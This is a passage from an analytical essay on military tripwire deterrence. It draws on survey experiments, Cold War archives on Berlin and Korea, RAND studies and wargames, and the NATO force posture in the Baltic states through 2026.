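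With these numbers, $T$ has to be more than 30, and Moscow has to believe that it might be. Suppose that Soviet leaders, like the attacker in the earlier tripwire example, would hold back only if they put the chance of war above one in three. If they thought $T$ was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, they would put that chance at one in four and attack. If they thought the range was 0 to 60, they would put it at one in two and hold back.

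### Surveys about soldiers' deaths

Researchers have tried to measure part of $T$ by asking people about imaginary crises. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, studied audience costs, the support a leader loses at home by making a threat and then backing down. In his scenarios, one country attacked its neighbor, and in some of them the American president threatened to push the invader out and then didn't. People disapproved of presidents who backed down, and disapproved more if the president had escalated further first or if 20 Americans had died in the early fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found something similar in Britain, using a scenario in which four combat pilots died.

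These results suggest that $T$ is more than zero, but not that it is large enough. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011) points out that Tomz didn't compare the political damage from backing down with the damage from going to war. A president who would lose ten points of approval by backing down might lose twenty by fighting.

Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave tested tripwires more directly in an online experiment, described in *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018). Each of 1,200 people read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. The researchers randomly varied 15 details, including how many American troops were stationed in the country under attack.

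| Detail in the scenario | Compared with | Change in support for intervening |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops present | No troops | About +3 points |
| Tens of thousands of US troops present | No troops | About +3 points |
| Alliance treaty | No treaty | About +5 points |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | About −6 points |
| Intervention will probably fail | Almost certain success | About −15 points |
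| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | About −8 points |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | About −17 points |

A small force had about the same effect as a large one, as Schelling might have hoped, but both effects were small. The war's expected toll mattered far more. This weakens the case for a tripwire in a place like Berlin, where a relief force would have had poor odds and might have started a nuclear war.

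However, nobody had attacked the American troops in these scenarios, so the experiment tested only the effect of their presence. Musgrave and Ward covered such attacks in two experiments, reported in the working paper *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). The attacks increased support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern looked more like a desire for revenge than concern for the country's reputation. In *The tripwire effect* (2023), Musgrave and Ward conclude that the effect is at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

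The difference between revenge and reputation matters because a president can influence how much people want revenge. Rachel Stein found that leaders can use vengefulness to win support for a war, but that a vengeful public doesn't usually force a reluctant leader to fight. A president who wanted to stay out could talk about restraint instead.

Surveys are limited evidence here because people answering questions about an unnamed country in 2018 had much less reason to care than Americans in 1961, who had been reading about Berlin since the blockade of 1948. The surveys also measure only public opinion, whereas Schelling thought America's reputation with Soviet leaders mattered most. A president might have fought to protect that reputation even if voters preferred to stay out.

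### Beirut, Mogadishu and the Atlantic

American troops have also died abroad without drawing their country into a larger war. A truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in October 1983, and 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993. Both groups had been sent to help keep the peace. The public didn't demand a wider war in either case, and the United States withdrew its forces within six months without a backlash.

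Neither place was worth nearly as much to the United States as West Berlin. In the example's terms, $L$ was close to zero, so even a large $T$ might not have been enough. These cases show that soldiers' deaths alone don't lead to war, but Schelling's argument holds as long as they add to a stake that already exists.

In an earlier example, the attacker was a major power. In October 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers in the Atlantic, killing 126 Americans. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. But Germany wasn't seizing anything from the United States, so this example doesn't quite match Berlin either.

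### Soviet intentions

The garrison's best-known success is that the Soviet Union never invaded West Berlin, but the garrison can have deterred an invasion only if Soviet leaders wanted to attempt one.

The Soviet Union repeatedly put pressure on Berlin. On June 24, 1948, it cut the land routes between the city and the western zones of Germany, which *The Soviet Union versus the United States* describes as the first direct confrontation between the two powers' military forces in the Cold War. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave. According to George and Smoke (1974), the United States did nothing beforehand to strengthen its position in Berlin and responded in a fairly conciliatory way, and the deadline gave way to talks. In May 1960 Soviet fighters forced down an American transport plane that had strayed off course, and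 border officials slowed barges with new inspections.

Soviet and East German records that came to light later suggest that Stalin didn't intend to invade West Berlin in 1948, and that Khrushchev didn't in the 1950s or early 1960s. Soviet and East German officials discussed how to prop up the East German economy, win Western recognition of East Germany and stop its people from leaving. They considered closing the routes into West Berlin, but in the known discussions they didn't consider taking the city, even as a contingency plan. In June 1959 Khrushchev said privately that it wasn't worth pushing the West to the wall for the time being. In the summer of 1961, officials debated how the West would react if East Germany closed its border.

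### Why the troops were there

Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, goes further and argues that states generally avoid tying their hands, because they want to be able to back out of a war that turns out to be a mistake. He finds that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not station small forces in Europe to act as tripwires. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American officials worried that soldiers' deaths might drag the United States into a war, and took steps to make such deaths less likely.

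Schelling gives a different account of the American divisions sent to Europe. He recalls that when the government asked Congress to approve them, it said explicitly that they were meant to leave Moscow in no doubt that the United States would automatically be involved in a war there. He cites no document for this, and those divisions were a much larger force than the Berlin garrison, so the two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Schelling later said that his theories had never directly influenced American Cold War policy, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*.

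Reiter's evidence about the crises contradicts the idea that presidents wanted a tripwire, but it also weakens his own case by supporting Schelling's claim about how one works. If officials tried to keep soldiers out of danger because deaths might force them to fight, they evidently thought that $T$ could be large. A garrison stationed in Berlin for other reasons, such as the occupation rights dating from 1945, can still deter an attack if the attacker expects the garrison's defeat to lead to war.

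The historical record gives less support to Schelling's idea of a process that gets out of hand. According to Gleditsch's summary, Reiter's book finds essentially no cases of crises escalating by accident. But there have been few crises between nuclear powers, and leaders who fear losing control may take more care to keep it.

### Evidence that could settle the question

A defender of the tripwire can reply that successful deterrence leaves little trace in the archives, because if the garrison made an invasion look obviously foolish, no Soviet official would have bothered to propose one.

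The archives are some evidence, though not very strong evidence, that the Western garrison did not work as a tripwire. Soviet and East German leaders talked at length about how the West might react to milder steps. If the garrison had been holding them back from a bolder one, somebody would probably have mentioned it, but the archives contain no such remark.

Schelling's defenders can also point out that the Soviet Union and East Germany put pressure on West Berlin without directly attacking the garrison, as his argument predicts. The Soviet side interfered with roads, barges and aircraft, and East Germany built its wall on its own side of the line. East and West also jockeyed over Steinstücken, a tiny piece of West Berlin cut off from the rest by East German territory. But these were also the easiest ways to put pressure on the city, so a government with no interest in conquering it might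 have done the same.

Soviet records would strongly support Schelling if they showed leaders rejecting an invasion because it would kill American soldiers, and would count heavily against him if they showed that the leaders wouldn't have wanted West Berlin even without a garrison. It would also help to know whether they feared the troops or American nuclear weapons, since the United States would have had those weapons with or without the garrison. The Soviet records on Korea are more useful in this respect, because Stalin asked how many American troops were there when he was considering an invasion.

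## American troops in Korea, 1949 to today

In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the leader of North Korea, asked Stalin to support an invasion of South Korea. Stalin's first question was how many American troops were in the South. Kim said there might be 20,000, and Stalin turned him down. When North Korea invaded in June 1950, only a few hundred American military advisers remained. These events come close to a test of how a garrison's size affects an attacker, although much else changed in those 15 months.

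### Stalin's two answers

Kim needed Soviet help to invade the South. Stalin had no objection in principle in 1949, but he worried about the balance of forces. Kim estimated that the South Korean army had 60,000 troops, so the Americans would have made up a quarter of the troops he faced. Stalin expected the Americans to "interfere in case of hostilities".

The last American combat units left South Korea in June 1949. In September Moscow asked North Korea how many Americans remained in the South and how much they could do. North Korea estimated that there were between 500 and 2,400, and expected American instructors to help organize the defense immediately.

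In January 1950 Kim told the Soviets that he could take Seoul within days. Stalin began to give way late that month and approved the invasion in April. He insisted on speed, because the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses". Kim promised that South Koreans would rise up in support, so the United States would find a popular communist government already in place. After the invasion began on June 25, Stalin heard that American bombers had been shot down, but he still told Kim that a quicker victory would make American intervention less likely.

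Paul Poast and Dan Reiter doubt that a small tripwire force can prevent a fait accompli. They think the size of the American force mattered because 20,000 troops, unlike a few hundred, could have slowed the invasion. They don't claim that the withdrawal alone caused the war.

The records leave little doubt that Stalin cared about both American troops and speed. But a force of 20,000 could both delay an invasion and serve as a large tripwire. North Korea would have had to kill or capture thousands of Americans, which would have made it harder for the United States to stay out. When the troops left, South Korea lost the delay and most of the tripwire, so comparing 1949 with 1950 can't show which of them had held Stalin back.

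### Other reasons for Stalin's change of mind

Kim wanted to invade in both 1949 and 1950, so American troops could prevent a war only by influencing Stalin. Their departure didn't persuade Stalin right away. He had North Korea's estimate in September 1949, but didn't begin to relax his opposition until four months later. He may have wanted to be sure that the Americans weren't coming back, or something else may have changed his mind.

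The most likely explanation is China, where the communists won the civil war that October. The United States hadn't sent an army to stop them, which suggested that it might not fight for Korea either. Tens of thousands of Koreans who had fought in China also came home to join Kim's army. Stalin also had a more selfish motive, since a war in Korea might help keep China from replacing the Soviet Union as the leading communist power.

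People often blame North Korea's invasion in June 1950 on a speech that January by Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who described a defensive line in the Pacific that left out South Korea. The speech is a weaker explanation than the withdrawal of American troops in 1949. Acheson also said that the United Nations would resist aggression beyond the line, and Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed his speech as a "smokescreen". Months later Stalin was still demanding secrecy and a quick victory, which would have mattered less if he had believed that the Americans would stay out.

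The withdrawal probably made an invasion more attractive, but so much else changed that year that it is impossible to say how much it contributed.

### Whether the advisers were a tripwire

American officials privately called the presence that would remain after the cuts a "trip-wire". But the American advisers worked with South Korean units and had no combat unit of their own, so North Korea could take Seoul without fighting an American unit. The United States also had no defense treaty with South Korea until 1953. North Korea's 1950 invasion is therefore weak evidence of how a force like the Berlin garrison would have performed.

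The United States fought anyway, and the dates show how much time a tripwire could have saved.

| Date in 1950 | Days after the invasion began | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 28 | 3 | Seoul falls |
| June 30 | 5 | President Truman commits ground troops |
| July 5 | 10 | The first American ground unit goes into battle |

A tripwire that made Truman's decision automatic could have saved at most the first five days. American troops would then have reached the fighting around June 30, two days after Seoul fell. The first unit to arrive had only a few hundred men, and the North Koreans quickly pushed past it. To save Seoul, South Korea needed an army that could hold the attackers for weeks.

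A tripwire might still have prevented the invasion. Stalin bet that the United States would accept a quick North Korean victory. He was wrong, but American policy had given him little reason to expect otherwise. A garrison that bound the United States to fight even after Seoul had fallen would have made the invasion much riskier for him.

Even that might not have been enough. In 1914 German generals assumed that Britain would join the war if they invaded Belgium, but invaded anyway because they thought British troops would arrive too late to matter.

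### RAND's comparison of heavy and light forces

Korea is only one case. *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020), a study by the research organization RAND, compares where in the world the United States kept different types of forces each year since 1946 with data on disputes between countries up to 2010. It distinguishes low-intensity disputes, which involve threats or shows of force, from high-intensity ones, which involve the use of force, up to and including war.

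Each observation covers one possible attacker and one possible target in one year, so North Korea against South Korea in 1985 and South Korea against North Korea in 1985 are separate observations. The statistical models estimate how the chance of a dispute changes with the American forces in the target country and in nearby countries, giving less weight to forces farther from the target.

The United States tends to send troops where war is likely, so a simple comparison could make the troops look like the cause of the danger. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the previous year's troop numbers and excluded forces already in combat. They also adjusted for alliances, territorial disputes and the likelihood that the United States would station forces in a given country, but they could not adjust for factors they couldn't measure.

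| American forces | In the threatened country | In nearby countries |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy ground forces, such as tank and artillery units | Fewer high-intensity disputes, perhaps more low-intensity ones | Fewer high-intensity disputes and fewer wars |
| Light ground forces, such as light infantry and airborne troops | More disputes, mainly low-intensity | No clear effect |
| Air defense units | Fewer low-intensity disputes | Fewer disputes, mainly low-intensity |
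| Fighter aircraft | No consistent effect | Mixed results |
| Aircraft carriers | Not tested | No clear effect |

The chance of a high-intensity dispute between two countries in a given year was about 3 percent. With the equivalent of 100,000 heavy troops nearby, it fell by roughly half.

The findings for forces inside the threatened country depend heavily on West Germany, which largely accounts for the benefit of heavy forces, and Japan, which accounts for almost all of the apparent harm from light ones. Japan hosts many light American units and has often been the target of North Korean and Soviet or Russian threats, but it might have faced those threats even without the troops. The result for heavy forces in nearby countries holds more widely, so it is more convincing. The US Army paid for the study, and the results favor tanks over ships and aircraft, but the researchers acknowledge these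 weaknesses.

Heavy forces might deter because they can stop or slow an invasion. They might also deter because they are hard to move, so stationing them abroad suggests that the United States intends to stay. The statistics can't distinguish between these explanations. A third explanation comes from a 1994 crisis with Iraq, one of the study's two historical cases. Iraqi records suggest that Saddam Hussein's government feared American ground forces because they could overthrow it, which air strikes probably couldn't.

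Frederick and his co-authors also studied about two dozen crises in which the United States rushed in forces after trouble had started. Little more than a quarter of these escalated to major clashes or war, compared with about two-thirds of all crises. But this approach depends on having enough warning, and they caution that such deployments have limited value against a sudden attack by a strong opponent.

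### Slack's case for small forces

In his doctoral dissertation, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, Slack (2018) argues that a small force can deter an invasion without the threat of nuclear war. If the attacker kills soldiers in that force, he says, nationalism in their home country makes it very hard for their government to back down. Nationalism exists almost everywhere, so the attacker can predict this reaction.

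Slack thinks other researchers underestimate small forces because they focus on sunk costs, which are low for a small garrison, instead of on how losing it would tie the government's hands.

Slack's theory also requires that the defending power be able to send a much larger force after the attack. The small force brings its country into the war, and the larger one takes back the territory or draws the attacker into a long fight. His example is Cyprus, where British troops could not deter an invader because Britain lacked the capacity to escalate.

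Slack doesn't use Korea as a case study, but the 1950 invasion fits his theory fairly well. The United States had the larger force, which recaptured Seoul that September, but had no real tripwire in place.

Later events in Korea are harder to reconcile with Slack's account of nationalism. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 people aboard. In 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes and clubs in the border zone. The United States responded to both with shows of force. Slack can fairly answer that neither attack was an invasion, and that under his theory tripwires don't prevent smaller attacks. But in 1976 uniformed soldiers killed uniformed Americans, which is supposed to set off the nationalist reaction. The reaction evidently wasn't strong enough to force a war on its own, which agrees with the small effects that Musgrave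 and Ward found in their surveys. If a tripwire works in Korea, its effect must depend heavily on the scale of the attack and the value of South Korea to the United States.

### The American force since 1953

After the 1953 armistice, the United States signed a defense treaty with South Korea and kept combat troops between the border and Seoul, where an invading army would have run into them. President Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions in 1971. President Carter planned to remove the remaining ground combat troops but dropped the plan in 1979.

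North Korea has not invaded again. The garrison may be part of the reason, but so may the treaty, American nuclear weapons and a South Korean army far stronger than it was in 1950.

Most of the American troops have since moved south. The main base, Camp Humphreys, is about 60 kilometers south of Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *US military confirms inactivation of Apache helicopter squadron in S. Korea* (2026). An artillery brigade stayed north of the capital, but an invader would now reach Seoul before reaching most of the Americans. The troops are more likely to survive the first days of a war, but North Korea would have to fight fewer of them to seize land near the border.

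The usual figure for the American force is 28,500. UA.News' *Number of US military personnel assigned to South Korea falls to 22,332*, relaying a Korea Herald report, gives 22,332 as the number assigned there on September 30, 2026, the lowest since the current records began in 2008. About 6,000 more were there on temporary rotations. The decline since December 2024 was in the Air Force, which had 1,345 fewer people there, while the Army had 335 more.

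On RAND's evidence, losing aircraft crews should matter less than losing heavy ground forces. But the Army has also shut down an Apache attack helicopter squadron with hundreds of personnel, and RAND counts Army combat aviation as a heavy ground force. The military hasn't said whether another unit will replace the squadron.

General Xavier Brunson, who commands the American troops in Korea, has defended the use of rotating units (Hwang, 2026, *US troop rotations amid ‘strategic flexibility’ push offer Seoul stronger deterrence*). An invader would have to fight a rotating unit just as it would a permanent one. But a rotating force shows less commitment to stay, because a government can shrink it quietly by not sending the next unit.

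President Trump's intentions add to the doubt. In August 2026 he told the Pentagon to "substantially reduce" joint exercises with South Korea (Pitas, Lawder and Kim, 2026, *Trump orders Pentagon to cut back military exercises with South Korea*). The two countries are also discussing whether South Korea should take over wartime command of its forces from the United States. Victor Cha, a Korea specialist, says Trump sees this as a way to bring American troops home (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump may view OPCON transfer as path to US troop withdrawal*).

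Congress has tried to prevent that. The defense law for 2026 restricts spending on cuts below 28,500 troops, but The Korea Times' *Trump signs annual defense policy bill restricting USFK troop reduction* (2025) notes an exception if the government certifies that a cut serves national security. The House's bill for 2027 would extend the restriction to other federal money, but it would lapse 60 days after the Pentagon made a similar certification (Stars and Stripes, 2026). A president could therefore still withdraw the troops after justifying the decision and waiting two months.

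### Triggering a response or slowing the attacker

The legal minimum applies to the total number of troops, whatever their jobs. That makes some sense for a tripwire, since an attack on support staff could also bring the United States into a war. It makes less sense for a force meant to slow an invasion, because 1,000 clerks can't replace 1,000 tank crew.

According to CSIS's *The Meaning of U.S. Troop Withdrawals from Korea*, South Korea's army would do most of the ground fighting, with American air, naval and intelligence support, while the American troops serve as the tripwire. CSIS therefore expects that removing one American brigade wouldn't undermine the defense, but it is less sure about the effect on deterrence.

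In June 1950, South Korea had neither an army that could hold Seoul for even a week nor an American force in the invaders' path to convince Stalin that the United States would fight. Today South Korea has a large army that can slow an invasion, so the American troops don't have to do it by themselves. A small country without such an army would need its allies to send enough troops both to slow an invasion and to convince the attacker that they would fight, or accept that help might come only after it had lost the territory.

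## NATO battalions in the Baltic states

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have small armies and long borders with Russia and its ally Belarus, so an invader might reach their capitals within days, as North Korea reached Seoul in 1950. Unlike South Korea then, they belong to a defensive alliance. They joined NATO, which unites North American and European states, in 2004, and Article 5 of its treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. NATO has also stationed troops in the three countries since 2017. The first units were too small to stop an invasion, and NATO has since been trying to build a force that could at least slow one.

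### RAND's war games

*Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (Shlapak and Johnson, 2016) describes war games that RAND ran between summer 2014 and spring 2015. Analysts and military staff played both sides on a map divided into hexagons 10 kilometers across. They moved counters representing aircraft squadrons and battalions (units of several hundred to about a thousand soldiers). Rules and tables based on combat models determined the outcome of each fight.

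In the games, NATO had about a week's warning, enough to fly in light infantry but not to bring up tanks. Poland's army stayed at home to guard its own territory.

| Forces at the start | NATO | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Ground combat battalions | 12 | 22 |
| Main battle tanks in the field | None | Four tank battalions |
| Separate artillery battalions | None | 10 |
| Combat aircraft squadrons | 18.5 | 27 |

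In RAND's wargames, Russian forces reached Riga, Tallinn or both in 36 to 60 hours. Seven of NATO's 12 battalions were lightly equipped Estonian and Latvian infantry, which Russian armor could pin down and drive around. NATO's aircraft destroyed many vehicles but didn't have time to stop the advance, because there was so little on the ground to slow it.

Tallinn is about 200 kilometers from the border by road, so an army that takes 60 hours to get there averages just over 3 kilometers an hour, a walking pace. Russia won even at that pace because NATO's heavy forces were so far away. The nearest American tank battalion would have used equipment stored in Germany and needed at least 7 to 10 days to arrive. With a week's warning plus the 60 hours, NATO had nine and a half days, so even this battalion might have been late unless NATO had sent for it almost at once. Armored units from the United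 States would have taken several weeks.

In further games, about seven brigades (units of several battalions each), three of them heavily armored, could prevent a defeat in the first few days but couldn't hold out indefinitely. Shlapak and Johnson estimated that three new American armored brigades would cost up to $13 billion for equipment, plus $2.7 billion a year.

### Criticisms of the games

Kofman (2016), in *Fixing NATO Deterrence in the East*, objects that the Russian invasion in RAND's war games had no sensible purpose. Shlapak and Johnson assumed that Russia wanted to show that NATO couldn't protect its members, but Russia could do that without conquering whole countries. Kofman also thinks that a Russia willing to risk world war would bring an army several times larger than the one in the games. It might bypass the capitals and advance from Belarus to Kaliningrad, Russian territory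 between Lithuania and Poland, cutting off every NATO soldier to the north.

RAND's team replied in *In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016) that some players on the Russian side had tried something like this. They had also tested the seven brigades against a Russian force 60 to 80 percent larger than the original, which is still well short of "several times larger". The finding that a small, light NATO force would lose quickly is therefore much better supported than the finding that seven brigades would be enough.

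The games also left out nuclear weapons, and Kofman doubts that a war between Russia and NATO would stay conventional. An army that reaches a city's outskirts may also fail to take the city. In February 2022 Russian troops reached the edge of Kyiv within days, but they never captured it and withdrew about five weeks later. Ukraine had a far larger army than the Baltic states, so the failure at Kyiv doesn't refute RAND's result, but it suggests that the fighting after the first 60 hours might be much harder for the attacker.

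Regnier, who studied the games' influence, argues that they and the network of people and institutions around them helped make a NATO deployment thinkable. That influence is a reason to check the games' assumptions, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### How a fait accompli defeats a tripwire

Suppose Russia attacks a Baltic state that hosts a single NATO battalion. It kills some of the battalion's soldiers on the first day, which trips the wire. It reaches the capital by the third day and holds the country within a week or so. The governments whose soldiers died may want to fight, but they no longer have a defense to reinforce.

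Shlapak and Johnson say NATO would have three bad options if Russia seized the Baltic states. It could build up an army and retake them, but this would take a long time, and Russia might meanwhile annex the land and call the counterattack an invasion of Russia. It could threaten nuclear war unless Russia withdrew, but it is harder to make someone give up what he has taken than to stop him from taking it, and Moscow might not believe that an American president would risk a nuclear attack on New York to free Riga. Or it could accept the loss, which might break up the alliance.

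This changes the calculation in the Berlin example, where the United States fought because fighting cost 50 and staying out cost 60, including 40 for the soldiers' deaths. Suppose that retaking a Baltic state costs 30 instead of 10, because the attacker has had time to dig in, and that the chance of general war is 6 percent instead of 4. The cost of fighting becomes

$$W = 30 + 0.06 \times 1000 = 90$$

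If staying out still costs 60, the defender accepts the loss. The soldiers' deaths matter as much to it as before, but to make it fight, they would now have to raise the cost of staying out by more than 70, instead of more than 30. Surveys suggest that soldiers' deaths increase support for war only modestly, so the deaths of one battalion seem unlikely to raise the cost that much.

A government angry enough to respond must also be able to get its troops there. If the larger follow-up force that Slack's theory requires went by land, it would have to leave Poland through the narrow strip between Kaliningrad and Belarus, where Russia could shell it from both sides, and then travel about 325 kilometers to Riga or almost 600 to Tallinn.

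Even if a defender can and will fight, an attacker may not believe it. Poast and Reiter (2021), in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, point out that Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990 all expected a democracy to accept a quick conquest. In each case the democracy fought, but the threat of a response had already failed to prevent the attack.

Kofman warns that Russia could surround NATO's troops and hold them hostage rather than kill them. Their governments might then hesitate to counterattack for fear of losing them. He still wants a tripwire in the Baltic states, but one that sets off punishment by air and sea, at a place and in a form that Russia can't predict. Such punishment wouldn't depend on getting an army to Riga, so Russia's speed on the ground would matter less, though the city might remain under occupation.

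### Encroachments too small to trigger a war

Kofman thinks Russia is more likely to take a tiny piece of territory. It might gather an army on the border for an exercise and then occupy a farmhouse on the Estonian side, or move the border markers a short distance, as it has done in Georgia. NATO would then have to either fire first at a large army over a few fields or show that Article 5 doesn't cover them. Schelling thought West Berlin was protected from this tactic because it was small and had exact borders. The Baltic states' borders with Russia and Belarus are about as long as the one that separated West Germany from the Soviet bloc, which is too long for a few battalions to watch every farm.

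Mueller and his co-authors reply that heavy forces also help against small attacks. In eastern Ukraine in 2014, Ukrainian forces were beating the separatists until Russia sent in tanks and artillery. If NATO had armored brigades nearby, Russia couldn't rescue a failed land grab so easily. This argument is persuasive for a seizure by irregular fighters that local police or soldiers could reverse, but less so for Kofman's farmhouse, where the Russian army is already at the border.

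Slack also expects a working tripwire to push a determined attacker toward methods that don't set it off. Russian flights in September 2025 are consistent with this. Drones and aircraft violated the airspace of all three Baltic states and several other members that month, according to NATO (2025). The allies consulted and sent more fighters, air defenses and ships to the region, but didn't treat the flights as an attack.

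The Glittering Eye's *Wargaming Russian Invasion in the Baltics* quotes a press account of a wargame of a limited Russian move against Marijampolė, a town in southwestern Lithuania. In the game, a German brigade stationed in Lithuania didn't intervene, partly because Russian drones had mined the roads out of its base. Franz-Stefan Gady, who played Russia's military chief, said his side had counted on German hesitation. Giedrius Premeneckas, Lithuania's real chief of defense staff, answered that his country would have had warning and could have dealt with a limited threat by itself, with 17,000 troops in peacetime and 58,000 after mobilizing.

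One game can't predict what Germany would do, but it identifies a weakness that RAND's count of brigades doesn't cover. Having a brigade already in place saves weeks of travel, which doesn't help if its government takes those weeks to decide.

### The battalions sent in 2017

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO agreed to put a *battlegroup*, a reinforced battalion with soldiers from several countries, in each Baltic state and in Poland. All four were ready by August 2017, with about 4,500 troops between them, according to NATO. Britain leads the one in Estonia, Canada the one in Latvia, Germany the one in Lithuania and the United States the one in Poland.

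NATO deliberately mixes nationalities in its three Baltic battlegroups. By October 2025, 20 countries were contributing to them, 13 of them in Latvia. An invader would have to fight soldiers from all over the alliance, so older members have "skin" in the region's deterrence, as Lanoszka (2020) puts it. If Russia thought each of the three lead nations had a one-in-four chance of going to war over the deaths of its soldiers, and those decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would fight would be 58 percent. That is well above the one in three that was enough to deter the attacker in the earlier example.

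The decisions wouldn't be independent, because each government would watch the others, and all might wait for Washington. Few of these countries could retake Latvia by themselves. Article 5 also lets each member decide what help to give. Spreading the risk among many countries makes some response more likely, but that response may not be strong or quick.

### From liberation to forward defense

Losing territory and later retaking it would be a catastrophe for the people who live there, even if a government in Brussels or Washington might count it as a success. In June 2022 Kaja Kallas, then Estonia's prime minister, said that NATO's existing plans would let Russia overrun her country, which the alliance would liberate only after 180 days. She argued that little would be left of a country as small as Estonia by then, and pointed to the killings of civilians under Russian occupation in Bucha,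 near Kyiv.

A plan to liberate the Baltic states later is also less believable, because every ally would have to choose war again after losing the first battle. RAND's *After Russia's Ukraine Invasion, Seven Assumptions* (2022), by a co-author of the 2016 report, argues that defending allies from the start is more credible and much cheaper than a bloody liberation.

At a summit in Madrid that month, NATO agreed to enlarge the battlegroups to brigades "where and when required", but it didn't put a full brigade in each country straight away. NATO says the Spanish-led battlegroup in Slovakia has shown that it can form a brigade in less than 10 days. Ten days is four times as long as the 60 hours that RAND thought an invasion might take, so the reinforcements would have to start moving while Russia was still preparing.

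Latvia's battlegroup became a brigade in 2024, and Canada planned to have up to 2,200 troops there by 2026. Militarnyi's *NATO's Multinational Brigade in Latvia Achieves Full Operational Readiness* reports the brigade is now fully ready. Atlantic Council's *European allies can boost NATO unity at the Ankara summit*, written before the July 2026 summit, says the Madrid promise has still not been fully kept and calls for full-strength brigades in all three Baltic states.

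Germany is going further in Lithuania by permanently stationing a complete armored brigade there, which it hasn't done in any foreign country since the Second World War. About 2,000 German soldiers were in Lithuania by December 2026, according to Stern's *Pistorius in Litauen*. The brigade is due to reach 4,800 soldiers and 200 civilians by the end of 2027. All its soldiers so far are volunteers, but it lacks specialists in fields such as logistics, and Germany will probably have to order several hundred people to go. The second phase of building its base will cost an estimated €1.33 billion, according to Arab News' *Germany prepares to deploy almost 5,000 troops in Lithuania next year*, and some soldiers are bringing their families. Its size, its permanent base and the soldiers' families make the brigade much harder to withdraw quietly than a unit that rotates every few months. Once complete,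 it would be one of the three heavy brigades that Shlapak and Johnson asked for.

Other changes are meant to save time. The allies have assigned particular units to defend particular countries and are storing more equipment nearby. A second corps headquarters, the German-Netherlands Corps, was due to take command in Latvia and Estonia in mid-2026, according to the Latvian National Armed Forces' *NATO strengthens Baltic security* (2026). Poland has reportedly said that it would send troops to an attacked Baltic state at once, without waiting for NATO to invoke Article 5 (UNN's *Germany will deploy a full-fledged combat brigade in Lithuania*). If Poland means it, this pre-commitment would remove the slowest part of the decision and add the Polish army, which stayed at home in RAND's games.

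Obstacles on the border would slow the attack itself. In 2024 the three Baltic governments agreed to build bunkers and barriers along their borders with Russia and Belarus, and in 2025 they left the treaty banning antipersonnel mines. *I played Putin in war game* (2026), an essay by a player in another exercise, recommends minefields and fortifications as cheap and quick ways to make an invasion less likely. Such obstacles suit this problem well because they slow only the side trying to cross. But they delay an army for long only if soldiers cover them with fire.

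### American troops in 2026

The United States has become a less certain part of the plan. Several hundred American troops quietly left Estonia in 2026 (Apps, 2026, *Quiet U.S. pullback in Eastern Europe sparks wider allied worries*). More than 1,000 left Lithuania in June without an immediate replacement. In September Lithuania learned that it would get an American tank battalion back (Zoria, 2026, *Lithuania gets its US tank battalion back*), while the Pentagon was considering withdrawing up to 40,000 troops from Europe.

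About 78,000 American military personnel were assigned to Europe on September 30, down from about 90,000 two years earlier (El Cronista's *US troops are leaving Germany as Donald Trump meets Vladimir Putin*). The 2026 defense law sets a minimum of 76,000. The Pentagon can stay below that for more than 45 days only after making formal assessments, consulting the allies and waiting another 60 days. More recent estimates put the next cut closer to 5,000, mostly from Germany, and countries close to Russia might gain troops. The Pentagon has postponed announcing the results of its review until 2027, according to UA News' *The Pentagon has postponed the announcement of its plans*.

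A tripwire force that stays only a few months is a weak deterrent, since an attacker can wait until it leaves. Losing a single tank battalion also matters more in the Baltic states than in South Korea, which has a large army of its own.

### Deterred or untested

Russia has never invaded a Baltic member of NATO. Kofman takes this as evidence that deterrence has held, and asks why Russia didn't attack during the years when the Baltic states were easy targets. Carnegie Endowment (2016) adds that Russia went to war with Georgia and Ukraine partly to keep them out of NATO, which would make little sense if Russia thought membership offered no protection.

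Alternatively, Russia may never have wanted the Baltic states enough to attack them, in which case NATO's promise has not been tested. Mueller et al. also put little weight on past restraint, because Putin's Russia had never invaded Ukraine before 2014 either.

On either reading, the battlegroups are at most a small part of the reason Russia hasn't attacked the Baltic states. Russia didn't attack them during their first 13 years in NATO, before the battlegroups arrived. If something deterred it then, it was the treaty and the American forces and nuclear weapons behind it. The record since 2022 is even harder to interpret, because most of Russia's army has been fighting in Ukraine while NATO's force in the region has grown. A harder test may come when that war ends and Russia can move those troops north.

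## Nuclear retaliation that does not need a fast decision

RAND thought Russian forces might need 60 hours to reach a Baltic capital. A nuclear missile fired from another continent takes about 30 minutes to land, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two American senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). One fired from a submarine can arrive much sooner. Leaders under attack may therefore have only minutes to decide whether to fire back, but nuclear powers have found ways to threaten retaliation without relying on such a fast decision.

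### How little time there is

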